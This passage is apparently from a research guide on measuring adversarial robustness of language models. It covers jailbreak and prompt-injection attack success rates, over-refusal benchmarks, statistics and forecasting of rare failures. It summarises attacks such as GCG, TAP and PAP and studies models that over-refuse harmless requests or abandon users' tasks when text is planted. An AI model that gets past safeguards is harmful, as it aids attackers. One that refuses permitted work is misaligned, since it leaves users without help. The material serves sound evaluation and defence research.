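The relationship was fairly strong for the retriever but weak for the reward model, which is the closest of the three to a chat model. Stronger training didn't help the reward model against inserted sentences. These figures relate robustness to the strength of training, not to a measured $\epsilon^*$, so they don't directly test $\epsilon^*$ as a stand-in. But they suggest that its usefulness would vary with both the model and the attack.

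A text attack that takes little compute is another possible stand-in. In the same study, simple edits and fluent replacements ranked seven versions of the reward model in nearly the same order by the average number of steps each attack took, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Among the rerankers, however, the version trained on inserted text took the fewest simple edits to break, 112 on average, yet was the most resistant to inserted sentences. Those succeeded against it 0.2% of the time, compared with 21.1% for the untrained version. A developer who chose a reranker by its resistance to simple edits would therefore have rejected the one that best resisted inserted text.

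Before relying on a stand-in, the tester can run both it and the full attack on several versions of the model and check that the results rank the versions in the same order. The versions should come from different training methods, because a stand-in that correctly ranks ten models trained with variants of CAT may fail on a model trained with paraphrases. The tester needs to repeat the check once developers start choosing versions by their stand-in scores, since they may be selecting models that score well on the stand-in but are no better against real attacks.

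## Checking that the gain is not just more refusal

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero under any attack and any budget. It would pass every test described so far, but *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) points out that it would also be useless. Adversarial training pushes models toward refusing more. In the MixAT experiments, for example, the correct reply to every attacked request was "Sorry, I can't do that." A model trained this way may learn to give that reply more often to all requests, not just harmful ones.

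To find out which happened, the tester also gives both models harmless requests and measures the over-refusal rate, the share that each model refuses.

### Two kinds of harmless request

XSTest has 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, divided into ten types of 25 prompts each. One type uses words with two meanings, such as "coke", and another consists of questions about violence in video games. XSTest also includes 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

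Röttger and colleagues sorted the replies by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. For example, a reply that objects to killing time at an airport and then suggests ways to do it is a partial refusal. Llama 2 70B, a chat model from 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without its original system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%.

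XSTest is easier for newer models. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger set by having a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each one into five harmless prompts that still sounded dangerous. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The full set has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B refused 5.2% of XSTest's safe prompts but 67.2% of those from OR-Bench. The OR-Bench prompts were presumably from the hard subset, on which Cui and colleagues measured a 69.3% refusal rate for the same model.

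The hard subset is good for detecting a change in refusals, but its refusal rate is far higher than ordinary users would see. It can also understate the harm from training if the starting model helped select the prompts. Those are prompts the starting model tends to refuse, so its refusal rate is already inflated before training.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces 580 single prompts, some safe and some unsafe, and a companion set of longer dialogues that tests whether a model takes the context into account.

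Testers also need ordinary requests, because refusing these affects far more people. Most models refuse few of them, so they reveal little about where a model starts refusing. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared several defences on XSTest and on everyday prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Over-refusal was generally worse on XSTest, but a rule-based filter called PPL also refused a very high share of the everyday prompts.

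If a share $w$ of harmless traffic sounds dangerous, the over-refusal rate across all harmless traffic is

$$o=w\,o_{\text{dangerous-sounding}}+(1-w)\,o_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Suppose the share of harmless requests that sound dangerous, $w$, is 2%. A model that refuses half of those and 1% of the rest refuses about 2% of all harmless requests. Raising the refusal rate on ordinary requests from 1% to 3% would add about as many refusals as there are dangerous-sounding requests. Evaluations should report the two refusal rates separately, because $w$ differs between a homework helper and a tool for security researchers.

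### What happened to Zephyr

*MIXAT* reports how Zephyr-7B and several adversarially trained models do on 40 harmless questions, and on MMLU and MT-Bench. The questions are simple and phrased like HarmBench's harmful requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and MT-Bench grades open-ended answers.

| Model | Plain questions answered | XSTest safe prompts answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
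|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 98.8% | 56.2% | 61.4% |
| R2D2 | 30% | 33.6% | 56.1% | 50.2% |
| CAT | 97.5% | 50.8% | 54.8% | 55.5% |
| PAP only | 97.5% | 94.0% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| MixAT | 97.5% | 74.0% | 55.8% | 54.3% |

R2D2 refuses about two thirds of the harmless requests in both sets, the plain questions and the XSTest prompts, so much of its resistance to attack may just be a general tendency to refuse. CAT answers 39 of the 40 plain questions but only half of the XSTest prompts, so a test using only the plain questions would have found almost no over-refusal.

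MixAT does much better than R2D2, though its 74% comes from a single training run. Repeating the training with three random seeds produced models that answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the XSTest prompts. For each model, at least one attack succeeded on 12.5% of requests. Models with the same measured robustness can therefore differ by more than 25 points in over-refusal, so a developer comparing training methods should run each one several times.

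R2D2 refuses most harmless requests, yet its MMLU score is only 0.1 points below Zephyr's. Multiple-choice tests are usually scored by checking which option the model assigns the highest probability, so the model cannot refuse. The team also ran these tests without the chat template, the formatting that marks off the user's message. With the template, R2D2 scored 47.8% on MMLU and Zephyr 55.6%. This 7.8-point gap is not negligible, but it is still small compared with the drop in harmless requests answered.

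Counting refusals doesn't measure the quality of the answers. The automated check on harmless prompts in *MIXAT* looked only for refusals, so a useless or garbled answer would count as compliance. The PAP-only model answers 94% of XSTest prompts, but its MT-Bench score is about as low as MixAT's. Refusal probably doesn't explain that drop, so the tester should also grade the answers.

### Refusal and robustness in three Claude releases

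A model's refusal rate can also affect how commercial releases seem to compare. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study independent of Anthropic, tested the company's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The lab's software tried each of 7,826 harmful requests on all three models, using both TAP, an attack that adapts to the model's replies, and PAP, which doesn't. Open models with their refusals removed wrote the attacks. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed each apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the reply was harmful.

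| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks, all attempts | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| TAP, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, only attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, only attempts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The combined success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled in the point release. To see what refusal contributed, it helps to split the rate in two:

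$$\mathrm{ASR}=P(\text{reply})\times P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{reply})$$

For TAP, this is about 84% × 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 52% × 9.7% for Fable 5. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first factor, so Franco attributes most of Fable 5's advantage under TAP to its declining to reply. Refusal can't explain the PAP results in the same way, because large differences remain among the attempts that got a reply.

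This doesn't invalidate Fable 5's advantage under TAP, because every request in the study was harmful, so a blank response was a good one. Blank responses would be a problem only if Fable 5 also gave them to harmless requests, and the study didn't include any. The last two rows also compare different sets of prompts, since the models didn't reply to the same ones. "Any reply" includes written refusals, so the split separates blank responses from all others rather than refusals from answers.

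The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain than the fall before it, because a newer attacking model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1. More importantly, the study can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, or of any other single kind of training, because a developer can change many things between releases.

### Plotting attack success against over-refusal

When models refuse different amounts, the tester can plot each one as a point, with over-refusal on one axis and attack success on the other. The tester can then rule out any model that is worse than another on both measures. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier.

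Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, made such a plot for 21 open models, using plain harmful prompts instead of attacks. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, these rates were 0.8% and 0.16%. Across all 21 models, over-refusal and unsafe answers were almost uncorrelated (correlation of −0.03).

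Cui and colleagues had earlier found a seemingly opposite result. Among their 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The two studies used different models and, more importantly, different measures. Cui and colleagues counted refusals for both kinds of prompt, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content, which a model can also avoid by giving a safe answer. Neither correlation shows how one model changes during training, so the developer still has to measure both rates before and after.

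A simple baseline helps in reading the plot. Imagine a version of the starting model that refuses a random share of all requests and sticks to its choice however the attacker rewords them. It has learned nothing about harm. If the starting model has attack success rate $\mathrm{ASR}_0$ and over-refusal rate $o_0$, then at a higher over-refusal rate $o$ the random refuser has

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{random}}=\mathrm{ASR}_0\cdot\frac{1-o}{1-o_0}$$

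A trained model should do better than this at its own over-refusal rate. Here is the comparison for the *MIXAT* figures, with over-refusal taken from XSTest. (R2D2 didn't strictly start from Zephyr, so its row is approximate.)

| Model | Over-refusal | PAP: random refuser | PAP: model | GCG: random refuser | GCG: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 66.4% | 30% | 65% | 29% | 0% |
| MixAT | 26.0% | 66% | 0% | 64% | 12.5% |

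Compared with refusing two thirds of requests at random, R2D2's training protected Zephyr better against GCG, the attack used in that training, but worse against PAP. MixAT does much better than random refusal against both attacks, so refusal alone can't account for its gains.

### Comparing at the same over-refusal rate

Ideally, the models being compared would refuse harmless requests equally often. This is easy to arrange for a filter with an adjustable threshold, and Redwood set its injury classifier's thresholds to give equal output quality. A chat model has no built-in threshold, but evaluators can add one.

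*MIXAT* stores the effect of training in an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model. Scaling the adapter by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model partway between the original and the trained one, and scaling it by more than 1 exaggerates the training. For MixAT on Zephyr, scales between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness, but above 1 usefulness fell considerably because of over-refusal. Varying the scale gives each training method a curve of robustness against over-refusal, so the tester can compare two methods at any given over-refusal rate.

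Another option is to train several versions and then compare those that answer a similar share of safe prompts. CAT answers 50.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, and a version of MixAT that used paraphrases in a fifth of its batches answers 52.4%. At least one attack succeeded on 70% of harmful requests against CAT but only 20% against this version of MixAT, which was therefore much more robust at nearly the same level of over-refusal.

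The starting model needs a matching version too, and the easiest way to get one is to add a system prompt that tells it to be careful. Cui and colleagues found that with such instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused around 20% more harmful prompts and 10% more harmless ones.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests against the starting model, which refuses 2% of harmless requests. After training, the attack succeeds on 25%, and the model refuses 15% of harmless requests. If a cautious system prompt lowers the starting model's attack success rate to 30%, with the same 15% refusal rate on harmless requests, then the prompt achieves 30 of the 35 points of improvement without any training.

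Measuring over-refusal also requires held-out harmless prompts, ideally from a different collection than the prompts used for tuning. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes a defence trained on 1,000 prompts sampled from OR-Bench and tested partly on OR-Bench's hard subset. Low over-refusal on that subset may not carry over to harmless prompts written differently.

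### Usefulness under attack

Refusal does more harm in a prompt injection than in a jailbreak, because the person left without help is the user, not the attacker. If the agent stops working whenever it finds planted text, anyone who can send the user an email can shut it down.

The tester therefore has to check two things in every attacked task: whether the agent did what the user asked, and whether it did what the attacker asked. Usefulness under attack is the share of tasks in which it did the first and not the second:

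$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i\,(1-H_i)$$

$T_i$ is 1 if the agent completed the user's task, and $H_i$ is 1 if it carried out the planted instruction. In this invented test, two training methods look equally good by ASR alone.

| Out of 200 attacked tasks | Starting model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out the planted instruction | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Completed only the user's task | 80 | 40 | 150 |
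| Did neither | 20 | 150 | 40 |
| ASR | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Usefulness under attack | 40% | 20% | 75% |

Method A made the agent abandon most tasks, so users under attack are worse off than before training. Method B taught the agent to ignore the planted text and continue with the task.

Evaluators should also run the same tasks with nothing planted, since an agent that was already bad at them will score poorly under attack as well. Planting harmless instructions, such as a colleague's note asking for replies by Friday, is useful too, because it shows whether the agent wrongly rejects them. XSTest similarly checks whether chatbots refuse safe prompts.

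Applying a jailbreak to harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe, shows whether the model refuses anything in a familiar jailbreak template. Such refusals may be acceptable, since few honest users write this way, but an attacker could avoid them by using a new template.

### When more refusal is worth it

Some developers may accept a lot of over-refusal. Turning away a few students with innocent questions seems a minor harm if one answer could help somebody make a biological weapon. Al Hasan and Biswas partly agree, noting that models that refuse a lot produce less harmful output in sensitive domains but risk being less usable. They conclude that neither refusing a lot nor refusing less is best everywhere.

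Whether the price is worth paying depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that come from attackers, $c_h$ the cost of a harmful answer and $c_r$ the cost of refusing a harmless request. If training lowers the ASR by $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ and raises over-refusal by $\Delta_o$, it does more good than harm when

$$\frac{c_h}{c_r}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\Delta_o}{\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}}$$

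Suppose training cuts the ASR from 60% to 15% and raises over-refusal from 1% to 10%. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, training is worthwhile when a harmful answer is at least 2,000 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. It is therefore surely worthwhile if the attackers want help with a biological weapon, but not if they want a rude limerick.

This calculation has to use the ASR at the number of attempts attackers actually make. If they can try 100 times, and training only lowers the ASR at 100 attempts from 100% to 95%, the threshold rises to about 18,000.

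An average over-refusal rate can also hide which people are most affected. In tests by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. In a high-stakes field such as biology, many harmless questions come from doctors and researchers whose work depends on the answers. A developer who accepts more refusal in one field should therefore measure over-refusal in that field and check that it hasn't risen in others.

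Some papers combine safety and over-refusal into one score, which hides the choice of how much weight to give each. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* averages the two with a weight of 0.5 on each. Two versions of MixAT, one that used paraphrases in 60% of its batches and one that used them in every batch, show how much the weights can matter.

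| | 60% paraphrases | All paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attack succeeds | 5% | 12.5% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 54.4% | 6.4% |
| Average with equal weights | 29.7% | 9.5% |
| Average with attack success weighted ten times as heavily | 9.5% | 11.9% |

The all-paraphrase version scores better when attack success and over-refusal have equal weight, and the other version scores better when attack success counts more than 6.4 times as much. The two versions differ by only three requests out of 40 in attack success but by 120 prompts out of 250 in over-refusal, so the evidence that the other version refuses more harmless prompts is much stronger than the evidence that it resists more attacks. If the developer publishes both rates, readers can apply their own weights.

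## How many tests are enough

A difference of three requests out of 40, like the one between those two versions of MixAT, can easily be due to chance. Chance affects the results at several steps of an evaluation, and more testing reduces its effect only at the steps the tester repeats.

### Where chance comes in

| Source | What can change | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Another 200 requests would include easier or harder ones | More requests |
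| Attack | GCG and PAIR make random choices and can end with different prompts | Rerunning the attack with new random seeds |
| Model's replies | The same prompt may get a refusal once and help the next time | More replies per prompt |
| Judge | A language-model judge may change its verdict on the same reply, and its error rates are themselves estimates | Repeated verdicts and more hand labels |
| Training | Another random seed produces a different trained model | Training again |

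According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, the same model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the likeliest token, which can reduce random variation between replies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature, because it changes the behaviour being tested and can make results vary more from one request to another. It also doesn't guarantee identical replies to the same prompt. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a toolkit for jailbreak tests, compared Llama 3.1 8B's replies to prompts processed singly and in batches. With standard software, the two matched only 19% of the time.

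### Why attempts are not independent tests

For $N$ requests with $K$ attempts each, Miller's analysis gives the variance of the average success rate as

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of success on request $i$. The first term comes from differences in difficulty between requests, and the second from luck in individual attempts. Extra attempts shrink only the second term, while extra requests shrink both.

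In a test with 200 requests, 100 attempts at each and a 20% success rate, treating the 20,000 attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.6 percentage points. But if the attack always succeeds on 40 requests and never on the other 160, the repeats add no information, and the correct interval is ±5.5 points. Real tests fall between these two cases. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error (the typical size of the chance error) was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

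A bootstrap gets this right if it resamples by request:

1. Draw 200 requests at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the attempts on each drawn request, for both models.
3. Recalculate both ASRs and the difference between them.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

If some requests are rewordings of others, the tester should draw the whole group together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrased questions. The same applies to requests that go through several attacks. If each of the 11 attacks in the MLCommons benchmark transforms all 264 requests, every system receives 2,904 attacked prompts, but the sample is still 264 requests. For a single hazard, the sample is only 24 requests, which gives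 an interval of about ±20 points around a 50% success rate. Maple and colleagues plan to reduce the margins of error in the next version.

Resampling requests doesn't measure variation that affects all of them at once. If GCG produces one suffix for the whole test, a lucky search raises the attack's chance of success on every request. The tester has to rerun the search to see how much the result varies.

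### What zero successes show

After zero successes in $N$ independent tests, the exact two-sided 95% interval extends up to the success rate $p$ at which $(1-p)^N$, the chance of $N$ failures in a row, is 2.5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.025^{1/N}$$

With 0 successes in 40 tests, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 8.8%. This interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A tester who only wants an upper bound can allow 5% at the upper end instead, which gives a limit of roughly $3/N$ when none of $N$ tests succeeds.

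| Tests with no success | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.012% | 0.010% |

MixAT's score of 0 out of 40 against the faster attacks was therefore compatible with the 6.7% that its developers later measured on 240 requests. The true failure rate is almost as uncertain when a test finds only a few failures. Redwood's baseline classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, which is compatible with any miss rate from 0.01% to 0.3%.

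Showing that the rate of successful attacks is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a success, each drawn independently from the population the claim covers. Making 100 attempts on each of 300 requests isn't enough, because about 1% of all requests could succeed every time without any of them appearing among the 300. The judge also has to detect every success. If it misses a quarter of them, the upper bound on the rate rises by a third.

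Even a correct bound holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure probability as a property of the model together with a distribution of prompts. An attacker who searches for prompts that work isn't drawing from the test's distribution. If one in 10,000 of all possible 20-token suffixes worked, there would be about $10^{86}$ working suffixes for an attacker to find.

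Ordinary rewording can also greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to write jailbreaks. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording most likely to produce one.

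### Comparing the two models request by request

In this invented test, the tester tries an attack once on each of 200 requests, against both models.

| | Succeeds on trained model | Fails on trained model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on starting model | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Fails on starting model | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

The ASR falls from 20% to 13%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if training had changed nothing. One way to calculate it treats the results as two independent samples of 200:

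$$z=\frac{0.20-0.13}{\sqrt{2\times0.165\times0.835/200}}\approx1.89,\qquad p\approx0.06$$

where 0.165 is the average of the two rates and 0.835 is one minus that average. McNemar's test uses only the 34 requests on which the models differ. Without a continuity correction, it gives

$$z=\frac{24-10}{\sqrt{24+10}}\approx2.40,\qquad p\approx0.02$$

The results differ because the independent-samples test allows for one model getting easier requests by chance, which can't happen here because both models got the same requests. McNemar's test compares the two models' results on each request. If training had no effect, each of the 34 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split as uneven as 24 to 10 is unusual in 34 coin tosses. The exact probability of a split at least that uneven is also about 0.02.

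Pairing also narrows the confidence interval. The improvement is 7 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 12.6 points in the paired analysis and from −0.2 to 14.2 in the unpaired one. Miller explains that pairing helps whenever the models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. Here, an unpaired test would need about 330 requests for each model to be as precise as the paired test.

The two ASRs alone are not enough to run the paired test. If the 26 successes against the trained model were all among the 40 against the starting model, $p$ would be about 0.0002, but if none were, it would be about 0.09. The tester therefore has to publish the verdict for each request, or at least the four counts inside the table.

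McNemar's test needs one verdict per request for each model. With several attempts per request, the tester can use the bootstrap above. Another useful check is to run the whole comparison on two samples from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. If such comparisons produce a p-value below 0.05 much more than one time in 20, the procedure is flawed.

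The tester can estimate the necessary number of requests in advance. Let $d$ be the share of requests on which the models will disagree, and $\delta$ the smallest improvement worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, Miller's formula becomes

$$N\approx7.85\times\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $d=17\%$, as in the example, detecting a 7-point improvement takes about 265 requests, and detecting a 3-point improvement takes about 1,500. Extra attempts per request can help when requests are scarce. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

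### One trained model or a training method

A developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know only how that model performs, so one training run is enough. Testing a claim that a training method improves robustness takes several runs, because the claim also covers models that nobody has trained yet.

The three MixAT runs described earlier answered between 62.8% and 88.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. Each score has a margin of error of four to six points from the random choice of prompts. The three runs put the method's average over all possible seeds at 75%, with a margin of error of about 32 points. Narrowing that margin would take more runs, because adding prompts would hardly change it.

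The same problem can undermine a significant result. Suppose a developer repeats the training from the paired example with four new seeds, and the five runs give improvements of 7, 2, 9, −1 and 5 points. The average is 4.4 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 9.3. The first model still appears to be more robust than the starting model, but the evidence that the method generally helps is weak. This interval also doesn't account for chance in the choice of requests, because all five models were tested on the same 200. A bootstrap that resamples both runs and requests accounts for both sources of variation.

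### Picking the strongest attack

Testers often try many attacks and report the one with the highest ASR. Because chance affects every measured rate, the highest rate is likely to reflect luck as well as the attack's strength.

If 20 attacks all have a true success rate of 20% and the tester runs each on 200 requests, the highest measured rate will average about 25%, assuming the chance errors are independent. If the tester ran that attack again on new requests, its measured rate would fall back to about 20%. The same drop can look like an effect of training. If the tester picks the highest-scoring attack on the starting model, keeps its 25% score, and runs the same attack on the trained model, the rate will be about 20% even if training did nothing, and the tester will see a 5-point improvement. Using the same requests for every attack makes the errors similar, which reduces this bias but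 doesn't remove it.

The strongest attack in a test can owe part of its success rate to luck. To correct for this, testers should choose the strongest attack for each model on one set of requests, then run the chosen attacks again on a fresh set and report only those results. They should try the same number of candidate attacks on both models, since a longer list makes a lucky high score more likely. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds doesn't have this bias, because the tester doesn't select a single attack to report.

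Making many comparisons also produces false positives. Ten versions of a model make 45 pairs, and at the 5% threshold about two pairs will seem to differ even if all ten versions are equally robust. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that ranking models requires pairing their results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the threshold by that number, so with 45 pairs, a difference would need a p-value below about 0.001 to count as significant.

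### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with one harmful prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. Several methods are meant to estimate such risks from a smaller test.

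**More attempts at the same requests.** Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the ASR at a large number of attempts $M$ from a smaller number $n$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_M\approx1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{M}\right)^{\alpha}$$

One way to forecast the attack success rate (ASR) over many attempts is to assume that the requests' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its parameter $\alpha$ from the number of successes on each request. If the ASR at 100 attempts is 50% and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 75%.

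They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on the first 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The naive method, which treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, was off by 12.04 points. The forecast assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from failures. It approaches 100% as attempts increase, so it will be too high if training has made some requests impossible. The same automated judges scored both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the small error doesn't show that the forecasts match what people would call harmful.

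**Rare replies to one prompt.** Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, sample from that version, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(r_j)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(r_j)}\,J(r_j,q)$$

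This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

Their ordinary sampling also shows how much a short test can miss. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 plain requests when it answered each one once at temperature zero. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. The judge's false positives could account for much of the second figure, since they add up over many samples.

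**The worst of many prompts.** Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous the most effective prompt will be among far more prompts than they test. They estimate each test prompt's probability $p$ of producing the harmful behaviour, even if no reply in the test was harmful, and convert it to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi+b$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds is then

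$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. Each tenfold increase in prompts then adds 0.5 to the highest score we expect to see.

| Prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

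Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability of failure on the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have missed by far more.

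Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word, the forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum add that the forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be most dangerous. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models.

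The second condition is especially doubtful after adversarial training, which may protect a model against common attacks but not against a rare one. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, which they designed to break this condition, GCG prompts made up 0.32% of attempts to extract a password. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, so the line described only the milder attacks. Fine-tuning the model to make its highest risks easier to forecast cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, but they warn that training on a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

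Eshra and colleagues search for rare failures in stages instead of extrapolating. They score a set of random prompts, keep the worst share, generate similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth, four stages reach failures that only 1 in 10,000 random prompts would cause. They have tested this on overlong and repetitive replies, not on help with harmful requests, and their prompts are artificial strings of tokens. They don't present the results as estimates of how often failures happen in real use.

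### What to report

Small technical details can change the result as much as training does. When the team behind *AdversariaLLM* corrected errors in how existing attack code splits text into tokens, GCG's ASR rose by up to 28% with the same model, requests and attack. For others to check a result, the write-up has to give the following figures:

- **Requests:** how many there were, where they came from, how many groups of near-duplicates they form, and how many overlap with the training data.
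- **Attack results:** for each attack, the number of attempts per request, the one-shot ASR and the ASR at k for both models, and the verdict on every request.
- **Baseline:** the same figures for plain requests, with the same number of attempts.
- **Difference:** the change in ASR with its 95% interval, the test used, and whether the calculation resampled requests, groups or training runs.
- **Attack budget:** queries, computation and human time, with the cost of finding a prompt separate from the cost of sampling replies to it.
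- **Attack selection:** how many attacks and settings the tester tried on each model, and the results of the chosen ones on fresh requests.
- **Judge:** its version, instructions and threshold, and the number of hand-labelled successes and failures it got right and wrong for each model.
- **Harmless requests:** how many each model received and refused, with ordinary and dangerous-sounding requests listed separately.
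- **Training runs:** how many there were, the result of each, and how the developer chose the final model.
- **Settings:** the system prompt, chat template, temperature, reply limit, batch size, numerical precision, hardware and random seeds.
- **Rare failures:** the number of independent tests, the upper bound, the source of the prompts, and how far any forecast goes beyond the data.
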